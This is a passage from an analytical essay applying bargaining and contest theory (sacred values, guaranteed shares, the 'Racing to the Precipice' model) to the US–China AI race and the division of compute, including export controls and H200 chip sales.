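Averages can hide people who refuse to trade at all, and some trades offend people even when they would gain from them. In the Austrian survey that Young describes about a hazardous waste site, 93 per cent of respondents thought it right to compensate the community that took the waste, and most of them favoured compensation in kind, such as a hospital, over money. But 67 per cent objected to an auction to find the community that would take the waste for the least money, and 84 per cent objected to paying another country to take it. Young argues that people are free to refuse trades they find unjust, demeaning or exploitative.

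Psychologists call something a sacred value if a person will not give it up for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people with such values react to peace deals. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises, but some ruled them out whatever the benefit. Among the settlers, 46 per cent took this absolute position on giving up land. Among the students, 54 per cent took it on Jerusalem and on the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80 per cent of the refugees took it on the right of return.

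The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept a Palestinian state on 99 per cent of the West Bank, with no refugees returning to Israel. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. This concession was symbolic, because Israel would not take in refugees under any version. The other experiments followed the same pattern, with benefits such as $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family or a life free of war, and symbolic concessions such as an Israeli apology.

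The added benefits reduced anger and support for violence among people who opposed compromise but not absolutely, as bargaining theory would predict, but increased both among absolutists. Ginges and colleagues report significance tests and charts but no numerical effect size, so their results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Adding a symbolic concession to the basic deal softened opposition among absolutists. It multiplied the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust by 0.518, which would lower a share of 50 per cent to 34 per cent. For refugees, it multiplied the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by 0.519. For settlers, it multiplied the odds of intense support for a violent response by 0.25, which would lower a share of 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would succeed,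 so they do not seem to have taken the concession as a sign that the other side would keep its word.

A symbolic concession may still be difficult for one side to make. In one experiment, settlers were offered Palestinian recognition of the Jewish people's historic right to the land. In another, a compromise requiring very similar recognition angered Palestinian students. Ginges and colleagues therefore recommend symbolic concessions by both sides, and Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, likewise suggest that such disputes may require each side to acknowledge the other's core concerns. The 2022 Israeli-Palestinian survey fits this advice, since every deal that both populations preferred to the status quo included an act of recognition.

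Technology can also become sacred, even without centuries of history. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more of deals to end it when the deals included money. The sample was small. Irtiqa (2010), a blog that quotes a press report on the study, gives it as 72 college graduates with an average age of 28. Of these, 22 per cent said that giving up the programme definitely needed to happen, 15 per cent did not object, 52 per cent would accept it if the benefits were great enough, and 11 per cent, or about eight people, said that no benefit could justify it. The study is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show how common such views are in Iran.

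If some people came to see a national AI programme the same way, perhaps out of national pride, paying their country to limit it could make them more opposed to limits. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, warns that attempts to buy off the most committed fighters could similarly backfire. It also says that ordinary calculation may play a large part in contests over power and resources. Most people in the Iranian sample were open to a trade, so a rival that assumed otherwise could miss a deal.

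### How claims become indivisible

Political scientists disagree about why people come to treat some claims as indivisible, and Powell summarises three accounts. Ron Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible by nature, and that territory can also come to seem indivisible as a dispute over it drags on. Monica Toft attributes ethnic violence to indivisible territory, such as a homeland that neither an ethnic group nor the state will share. Stacie Goddard argues that indivisibility arises during bargaining, from the way each side justifies its claim.

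Goddard's account matters most for AI because governments are still choosing how to justify their claims. A government that presents export controls on chips as a temporary safety measure can later exchange them for inspection rights. If it has told voters that only the controls protect them from foreign domination, the same exchange will look like surrender, and the government will have less freedom to make it even though the chips' value is the same. If Hassner is right about long disputes, rivals also have reason to bargain early.

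Fearon and Powell doubt that claims of this kind explain war. Fearon expects most disputes to leave room for side payments, so he asks what stops leaders from finding an intermediate settlement. One answer, like Goddard's, is that leaders have limited their own options by how they justified their claims. That would explain why they fail to make a trade, but it wouldn't show that no trade exists.

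Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but his argument for a lottery would apply even to a holy city that neither side will divide. The argument depends on people caring only about their chances of getting the city and the losses from fighting for it. Some may also care how they win or lose it. A person who holds the city sacred might think it right to risk losing it in battle but shameful to risk it on a coin toss. If enough people on one side felt that way, that side might reject a lottery even if everyone trusted the other side to honour it.

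Neither Ginges and colleagues nor Cavatorta and colleagues asked anyone to choose between a lottery and a war, so this objection to Powell remains untested. The experiments measured the feelings of ordinary people, and their leaders may be more willing to trade. But public anger can decide which leaders hold power. Ginges and colleagues point to the Palestinian election of 2006, in which Hamas won only 44 per cent of the popular vote to 41 per cent for its more secular rival Fatah, but took 57 per cent of the seats. In an election that close, a symbolic concession that won over a few per cent of voters could keep in office a leader willing to make a deal.

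## How a guaranteed share changes the effort spent on winning

Rivals who cannot agree on any of the settlements described so far may keep competing for years, but they can still agree to put less of the goal at stake. Each side gets a guaranteed share, and they compete only for the rest. Powell's arithmetic treats the losses from fighting as fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how much this saves. In economists' models of contests, each side chooses how much to spend depending on what there is to win.

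### How much rivals spend

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980, and Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, set out its solution for two equal rivals. A and B compete for a prize worth *V*. A spends *a*, B spends *b*, and neither gets its money back. A's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, *a*/(*a* + *b*), so if A spends twice as much as B it will win two times out of three. On average, A gains

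*aV*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

A should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. It reaches that point when

*bV*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1.

B faces the same choice, so equal rivals spend the same amount. Setting *b* = *a* gives *V*/(4*a*) = 1, so each side spends *V*/4. If the prize is worth $100, each spends $25 for an even chance of winning it and comes out $25 ahead on average. Together they spend half the prize's value, so in Powell's terms *d* is 0.5. If each spent only a token amount, they would have the same odds and each would expect almost $50, but then either side could greatly improve its odds by spending a little more.

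Extra rivals make the contest more wasteful. If *n* equal rivals compete, each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², so three rivals together spend two-thirds of the prize's value and five spend 80 per cent. Each is left with *V*/*n*² on average. With the value curves used earlier, an equal share is worth *V*/*n*ᵏ, so they would all prefer an even split to the contest if *k* is below 2.

Now suppose that the two rivals set aside a fraction *s* of the prize and divide it equally whoever wins. They compete for the remaining (1 − *s*)*V*, so each spends

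(1 − *s*)*V*/4.

With *s* = 0.6, each side spends *V*/10. If the prize is worth $100, each side is guaranteed $30 and spends $10 for an even chance at the remaining $40. Each nets $40 on average, compared with $25 when the whole prize is contested.

Equal rivals always each spend a quarter of the difference between what the winner gets and what the loser gets, here $70 minus $30. A guaranteed share therefore reduces their spending only if it comes out of the prize. If an outside source gave each side $30 instead, they would still be competing for the whole $100 and would spend just as much as without the grant.

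The guaranteed share can differ between the two sides, and unequal rivals may need it to. Suppose that every dollar A spends counts as much as four of B's, as in the more lopsided pairs of the coin-toss experiment. In a contest for $100, each spends $16 and A wins 80 per cent of the time, so after spending, A expects $64 and B expects $4. If they set aside $60 and split it equally, A would expect only $55.60 and would refuse. If A received 80 per cent of the $60, A would expect $73.60 and B would expect $13.60. Both would gain, and each would spend only $6.40 competing for the remaining $40.

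Lower spending does not always leave the rivals better off. If the goal has a steep value curve, with *k* = 2, the winner's 70 per cent is worth 0.49 and the loser's 30 per cent is worth 0.09. The difference is 0.4, so each side still spends only 0.1. But dividing the goal destroys 42 per cent of its value, so each side expects 0.19, less than the 0.25 it would expect from competing for the whole goal. If the goal is useful only to a majority holder, guaranteeing the loser 30 per cent does not even reduce spending, because the winner's 70 per cent is worth as much as the whole goal and the loser's 30 per cent is worth nothing.

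### Sharing in proportion to effort

Rivals could also divide the whole prize in proportion to what each has spent, so that neither loses everything. If they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, this doesn't reduce their spending. A receives the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the prize for certain, instead of having that chance of winning all of it, so the formula for its average gain is the same as before and each rival still spends *V*/4.

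Dividing a contested goal reduces the effort spent on winning only if no side can get a larger share by making more effort. For example, if countries divided the use of a shared AI data centre according to how many chips each owned, they would have an incentive to buy more chips before the count. Basing the shares on population, or on how many chips each country owned on a past date, would remove that incentive.

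In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) tested whether people spend as much on a proportional share of a prize as on a chance of winning all of it. They had 144 students at Purdue University compete in pairs for 100 francs of laboratory money under three rules. Under one rule, the better performer took everything. Under another, a lottery decided the winner, and a player's chance equalled his or her share of the pair's total performance. Under the proportional rule, each player received that share of the prize. Every student played 20 rounds under each rule, against a randomly chosen opponent each time.

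Luck also affected the results, because the computer multiplied each player's effort by a random number, between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the others. Each extra unit of effort also cost more than the last, so 20 units cost 4 francs and 40 cost 16. This lowers the predicted spending in the lottery from 25 francs to about 12, or 10 when luck matters more. The table gives the average cost of each player's effort in francs, calculated from players' earnings.

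| Rule | Less luck: predicted | Less luck: actual | More luck: predicted | More luck: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 50 | 43 | 25 | 29 |
| Lottery | 12 | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Proportional shares | 12 | 23 | 10 | 21 |

Students spent about a quarter less under the proportional rule than in the lottery when luck mattered less, and about an eighth less when it mattered more. In theory, they should have spent the same under both rules. The difference in spending was statistically significant in both cases, but the gain in earnings was not quite significant when luck mattered more. Proportional division seems to reduce spending somewhat, but students still spent about twice as much as predicted or more under both rules.

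Some of the excess probably came from people who enjoy winning. When Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero francs, almost 60 per cent of the students still paid to try to win it. Those who paid more also tended to try harder in the other contests, and this link was about twice as strong in the lottery as under the proportional rule. Students who disliked risk made less effort under all three rules. A dislike of unequal results, which other researchers had suggested to explain the difference between the rules, did not predict how hard the students competed.

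Proportional division can also bring in more competitors. In an earlier experiment, *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) found that more people entered when the prize was proportional, and that their total achievement was higher than under winner-take-all. Weaker players were less discouraged because they no longer needed to come first to earn something. This is useful to an employer who wants more work done, but in an AI race, rewarding every country for its progress could draw in some that would otherwise have stayed out.

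### Paying a rival before the contest

Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested side payments with 104 students, who competed in pairs for 60 francs in each of 30 rounds and changed opponents every round. Effort had a constant price, and the predicted spending was 15 francs per player. In sessions without side payments, players spent an average of 29.3 francs, so each pair gained an average of only 1.4 francs per round instead of the predicted 30.

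In other sessions, one player could offer the other a payment to give up the prize, and a player who accepted had to stay out of the contest. In theory, the proposer should have offered 15 francs, which is what the contest was worth to the other player, and the other player should have accepted. Proposers offered 26.2 francs on average, but the other players refused about a third of the offers. They accepted 17 per cent of offers up to 20 francs, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. The average refused offer was 23.3 francs, while the contests that followed a refusal were worth only about 3.5 francs to each player.

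People who made low offers as proposers also tended to refuse more often once they switched roles, which suggests that some preferred to compete. Others may have refused offers they thought unfair, especially as the computer had chosen the proposers at random. Even with so many refusals, the average pair gained 42.8 francs, and 87 per cent of that gain came from avoiding contests.

In the remaining sessions, players could accept the payment and keep it even if they then competed for the full 60 francs. In theory, the payment should therefore have had no effect on spending, and proposers should have offered nothing. Instead, they offered something 68.5 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent of pairs avoided the contest. Spending fell to 24 francs each, and the average pair gained 18.7 francs. Lower spending accounted for 61 per cent of that gain, and most of the gain went to the players who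 received the offers.

An offer may have helped by showing that the proposer wanted to cooperate. Players who accepted a payment and then competed spent 22.9 francs on average, compared with 28.6 for those who refused one. But players who accept payments may simply be less aggressive, and the overall fall in spending was only marginally significant. These results are not strong evidence that a payment makes people compete less when they are still free to compete.

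Neither research team tested a guaranteed share, and the excess spending that both teams found is a reason to expect less from one than theory predicts. Suppose that winning itself is worth *w* to each side, on top of the prize. Each then spends

((1 − *s*)*V* + *w*)/4.

If the pleasure of winning explained all the excess spending in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's sessions without payments, *w* would be about 57 francs, nearly as much as the prize. Guaranteeing 60 per cent of the prize would then cut spending by less than a third, from 29 francs to 20, when in theory it should fall by 60 per cent, from 15 to 6. The guarantee could reduce spending by more than this, because some players may have overspent by misjudging the odds. For a positional good such as national advantage, however, being ahead is much of what the rivals want, and they cannot set aside part of that for the loser.

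### Races in which teams cut corners

AI developers can compete by taking risks as well as by spending money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of how this could lead to disaster. In its model, *n* teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest finishes first. Its AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team can gain a lot by cutting corners when *µ* is small, but capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large.

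A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The parameter *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the amount of the cut divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *qe* to the team, because the AI works only with probability *q* whoever builds it. On the other hand, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *qe*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

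*q* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent if the loser gets nothing (*e* = 1). If the winner's payoff stays at 1, the chance falls to 50 per cent when the loser's payoff is 0.5, and to zero when it is 0.75. A guaranteed share comes out of the winner's payoff. If 60 per cent is guaranteed and divided equally, the winner gets 0.7 and the loser 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 56 per cent. More teams make the race more dangerous. With five teams and nothing for the losers, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent, and the losers' payoff would have to reach 0.9 to eliminate it.

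The loser's payoff also matters when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by *e*, because if it were any more careful, the team behind would cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's maximum safety level is 0.2 if the loser gets nothing, but 0.4 if the loser gets half as much as the winner. With two teams and *µ* = 0.5 again, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible leads is 83 per cent when the loser's payoff is 0, 67 per cent when it is 0.5 and 42 per cent when it is 0.75. These risks are all higher than when the teams know nothing, so inspections that reveal who is ahead could make a race more dangerous even as they help enforce a deal.

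Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at 0, so their model does not show what happens when teams become more afraid of one. It is easy to extend. If a disaster costs every team *C* instead of leaving it with 0, then

*q* = *µ*(1 + *C*)/(*en*).

Raising *C* from 0 to 1 or halving *e* doubles each team's safety level, up to the limit of complete safety. Teams are more careful when they fear catastrophe, because they have more to lose by winning recklessly, and when the loser's payoff is better, because they have less need to win. Rivals can therefore reduce risk by improving the loser's payoff, even if nobody becomes more afraid.

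Unlike in the preemption model described earlier, fear of a disaster gives teams a reason to take more care here, because a more careful team is less likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

Benefits that both sides receive also have a different effect here than in the contest for money. If safe AI produced medicines worth an extra 1 to every team, whichever team built it, the difference between winning and losing would stay the same. But a disaster would destroy those benefits too, so each team would double its safety level, as it would if *C* rose to 1.

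### When states would rather pause

*Racing to the Precipice* lets teams choose any level of safety, but a government may face a choice closer to yes or no. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and corresponds to *e*. If control is lost, each state loses *C*. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let *C* vary, and it can be larger than the value of winning.

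Their conditions for pausing can take a simple form. A state pauses if

(1 + *C*)/*W* ≥ *K*,

where *K* depends on the state's chance of winning, how much racing would improve it, and whether the rival is racing. For two equally capable states, and with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, *K* is 2.59 if the rival pauses and 9.86 if it races. The table shows how large *C* must then be before a state will pause.

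| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Loser's payoff | *C* needed if the rival pauses | *C* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.93 |

If both states put *C* at 1, they will race when the loser gets nothing. If the loser's payoff rises to 0.3, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too, even though neither fears losing control more than before. Greater fear could have the same effect if *C* rose to 1.59 while the loser still got nothing. If the loser's payoff were at least 0.61, each state would pause alongside its rival even with *C* at 0. But neither state would pause alone at these levels of fear, so they would still have to trust each other.

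A better payoff for the loser matters most to the state that expects to lose. Suppose one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause, and *C* is 3. If the loser gets nothing, the stronger state will pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state will race, because it would pause only if *C* were at least 3.56. Raising the loser's payoff to 0.3 lowers that threshold to 2.19, so both states pause.

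Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to become more likely mainly because people have become more worried about losing control. They cite open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government now puts *C* above the level needed for a pause. A guaranteed share would lower that level, provided the likely loser believed it would receive the share.

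Roussel and colleagues' model may also overstate the benefits of a real moratorium. In the model, a state that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk, so a joint pause amounts to a safe race. A ban that stopped both states from building it would deprive them of the benefits of a safe win. The model also assumes that the states choose only once and that the race ends when one of them succeeds, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might continue its own project.

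A side that expects to lose the race might also attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which people play governments and technology companies competing to develop transformative AI. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The three people who ran the games came to think that agreements protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states were critical to a good outcome. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. If they are right, guaranteeing the loser's autonomy could give it less reason to attack as well as less reason to rush. But these are their impressions, and they did not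 run matched games with and without a guarantee.

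## Dividing compute

Compute is easier to divide than most things that rivals fight over, because they can count chips, ship them abroad, rent them out by the hour and measure how much each customer uses. Half of Hendrycks's imagined training system might be worth almost nothing, but whether the same is true of real compute depends on what its owner wants to do with it. Running a finished model for users makes different demands on chips from training a new one to match the most capable systems of the day.

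### Running models

A data centre that runs models handles a huge number of separate requests, each using only a small part of its capacity. If two owners split the centre, each can serve about half as many users. Half the centre should therefore be worth about half as much as the whole, or slightly more if each owner serves its most valuable users first.

Splitting a centre also adds little to its cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. Such a centre, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. Most of the investment goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. Two 50-megawatt centres would together need about as much equipment and could earn about as much income, although they would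 duplicate some staff and construction work.

Some proposals already treat computing capacity for running models as easier to share than capacity for training them. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends that the United States and its closest allies keep frontier training for themselves while supplying less advanced computing capacity to partners around the world. Beijing also seems to distinguish between training models and running them. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Chinese officials told several companies they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running models.

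Dividing compute by use is hard to police because many chips can both train and run models. A side that accepted compute only for running models could later use it for training.

### Training at the frontier

A training run needs many chips working together on one model. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt centre as large but too small for frontier training. Four owners who split Abilene equally would each have a good place to run models, but none could train a frontier model there alone.

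The world's total compute is large enough for several rivals to clear this threshold at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share at roughly a quarter, and Google uses part of that to serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models at the same time as Google, so the three cannot each need more than a third of the world's compute. If the United States and China each had half, both could train frontier models. The example in which half is nearly worthless fits a single cluster much better than the world's total.

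Smaller claimants may still fall below the threshold. In 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. A few per cent of the world's compute can be very useful to European companies that run models and still not give any European government an independent frontier developer.

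The threshold also changes over time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. If a cluster must be large relative to rivals' clusters, each new one raises the amount everyone else needs. A joint limit on the largest clusters would do the opposite, and could make a small share more useful.

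### How far behind the followers are

If compute had a steep threshold, developers with less of it should be far behind. A rough way to check is to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the trained parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

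The lag is longer on some narrower tests. An October 2026 comparison of cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect. If that also held for Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

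Measuring the gap in months can also hide how far ahead the leader is, because a leader that is improving quickly can be much stronger than a follower only a few months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

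Even an eight-month lag is short for a goal that supposedly loses most of its value when divided. But these figures compare types of model, not amounts of compute, and followers can learn from the leader. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. Egan notes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The short lag may therefore show what a developer can do with a small share of compute after another developer has worked out the method. If every developer had only a small share, there would be no such leader to copy.

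### The delay from having half

Progress in algorithms gives another way to estimate what a smaller share would cost. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. If that continues and both sides use the same methods, a side with a fraction *x* of another's compute can train an equally capable model later by

8 log₂(1/*x*) months.

The delay is eight months with half of the compute, 16 months with a quarter, and about 27 months with a tenth. These delays shrink if the side's supply of chips grows. If that supply doubles every year, each halving of the share adds 4.8 months instead of eight.

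By this formula, a lag of four months corresponds to about 71 per cent of the leader's compute, or 56 per cent if chip supplies double every year. Z.ai and other Chinese developers probably have a much smaller share, because the United States restricts their supply of chips. Copying may explain why they are closer to the leader than the formula predicts.

Under an even split, both sides would reach each new capability up to eight months later than a sole owner would, but neither would be behind the other. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. If delaying a model were proportionally no more costly, an eight-month delay would cost less than 4 per cent of the model's commercial value. Evenly matched rivals would then prefer the split to any fight that destroyed more than that share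 of the value.

That estimate counts only the cost of delayed income. It leaves out what a sole owner might gain from having no rival at the frontier, and it assumes that a lead does not grow by itself.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead could grow if AI systems did much of the research on their successors. Egan thinks the countries with the most compute are likely to enter a self-reinforcing cycle that makes it increasingly hard for others to catch up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that stronger models bring developers more customers, more revenue and better internal tools for building the next generation. If so, a side with twice as much compute might make much more than twice the progress.

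Two quantities determine how strong this effect is. Suppose that 1 per cent more compute would add *a* per cent to research output if AI did none of the research. Suppose also that each 1 per cent of extra output speeds up later research enough to add another *f* per cent. The gains from 1 per cent more compute are then *a*, *af*, *af*² and so on, and if *f* is below 1 they add up to

*a*/(1 − *f*).

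If the goal is worth as much as the research it produces, this total is the exponent *k* of the value curve.

| *a* | *f* | *k* | Value of half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

AI-run research therefore makes compute harder to divide only if it outweighs diminishing returns, which occur when *a* is below 1. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the goal's value, two evenly matched rivals would accept an even split when *f* is at most about 0.24 if *a* is 1, or about 0.62 if *a* is 0.5. If *f* reached 1, the gains would not level off, and a small lead could grow until something else, such as a power shortage, slowed it.

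If *f* were already high, the leaders should be pulling away. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months and 7 points, compared with four months and 8 points since January 2026. The change is small and the two estimates cover different models, so there is little sign of a runaway lead so far, though copying could be hiding one.

The gap may also widen for other reasons. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report predicting that the gap between leading American and Chinese models could grow through 2027. The report attributed this to tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation. A wider gap would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI-run research has made returns to compute increase.

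### Export caps and the Gulf agreements

The United States and China have not agreed on how to divide the world's compute, so there is no direct test of whether a split would reduce their rivalry. The nearest cases are limits and sales that the United States decided on alone or negotiated with other countries.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule capped compute exports to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls such exports, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The caps therefore provide no evidence about how countries behave after receiving their shares.

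The caps may still have affected what other governments expected. Egan thinks the rule showed that Washington was willing and able to control access to compute, and reports that even close allies were calling for alternatives to American supply. She attributes their scepticism to Washington's growing use of economic tools for security, not to the caps alone. A cap also lacks the main attraction of a guaranteed share, because it limits how much compute a country may have without guaranteeing it any.

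The Trump administration took a different approach in the Gulf. Its agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Agreements between companies in the United States and Saudi Arabia covered more than $80 billion of AI investment.

Each side had something the other wanted: the United States had chips, and the Emirates had money, energy and the ability to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to operation in the Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a year's delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices, so fast construction is valuable in a trade.

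These agreements divided compute between partners, partly to help them compete with others. Egan wants such partnerships to draw Gulf states closer to the United States and crowd out Chinese technology, with safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute. A deal that serves these aims may improve relations with Abu Dhabi but worsen relations with Beijing.

Moving compute also exposes it to different enemies. Iranian drones have hit data centres in the Gulf, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned centre in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the Emirates first of ten countries for data-centre returns when they ignore the war, but sixth when they assume a prolonged conflict that delays construction by a year and raises building and insurance costs.

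The Emirates' share is not guaranteed either. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips there unless every organisation involved is preapproved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Selling older chips to China

US policy on Nvidia's H200 chip came closer to offering China, its main rival, a share. In December 2025, after trade negotiations and a meeting with Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS set the terms the following month. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and exports could not reduce the supply available to American buyers.

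The US government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. It could do so because the H200s, which Nvidia's manufacturer makes in Taiwan, had to enter the United States on their way to China. The tariff resembles a side payment to the party giving up part of its advantage. If American customers bought two chips for every one sold to China, China would get a third of the total. But it would not get Nvidia's best chips. The H200 is two generations behind the company's newest family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

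The US approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China was slow to let the chips in. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official told Congress in July 2026 that very few had reached China or Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was allowed apparently up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

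CNA attributes Beijing's caution to its reluctance to rely more on American technology, even though Chinese companies need the chips. If a country builds its AI industry on a rival's chips, the rival can later hurt it by cutting off supplies. This risk made the offer worth less to Beijing than the computing power it contained. American supporters of the sales made the risk harder to ignore. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026) recounts the Nvidia chief executive's argument that the sales will make China dependent on American technology, which appeals to Washington but gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

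Huang also argues that a ban would push China to develop its own chips faster. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts instead that sales would boost China's chip industry. Both may overstate the importance of American policy, since Beijing restricted imports and promoted domestic processors even when Washington was willing to sell.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it was no longer shipping them, but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Huang resigned that month and then returned, and in early December he again told Congress that banning all chip sales to China would be a mistake.

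### Limiting rented compute

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, and Chinese companies could rent the chips in those countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider did not send the customer any hardware or software, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Restrictions on ownership had therefore shifted some Chinese demand to renting chips abroad.

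The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also limits use. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

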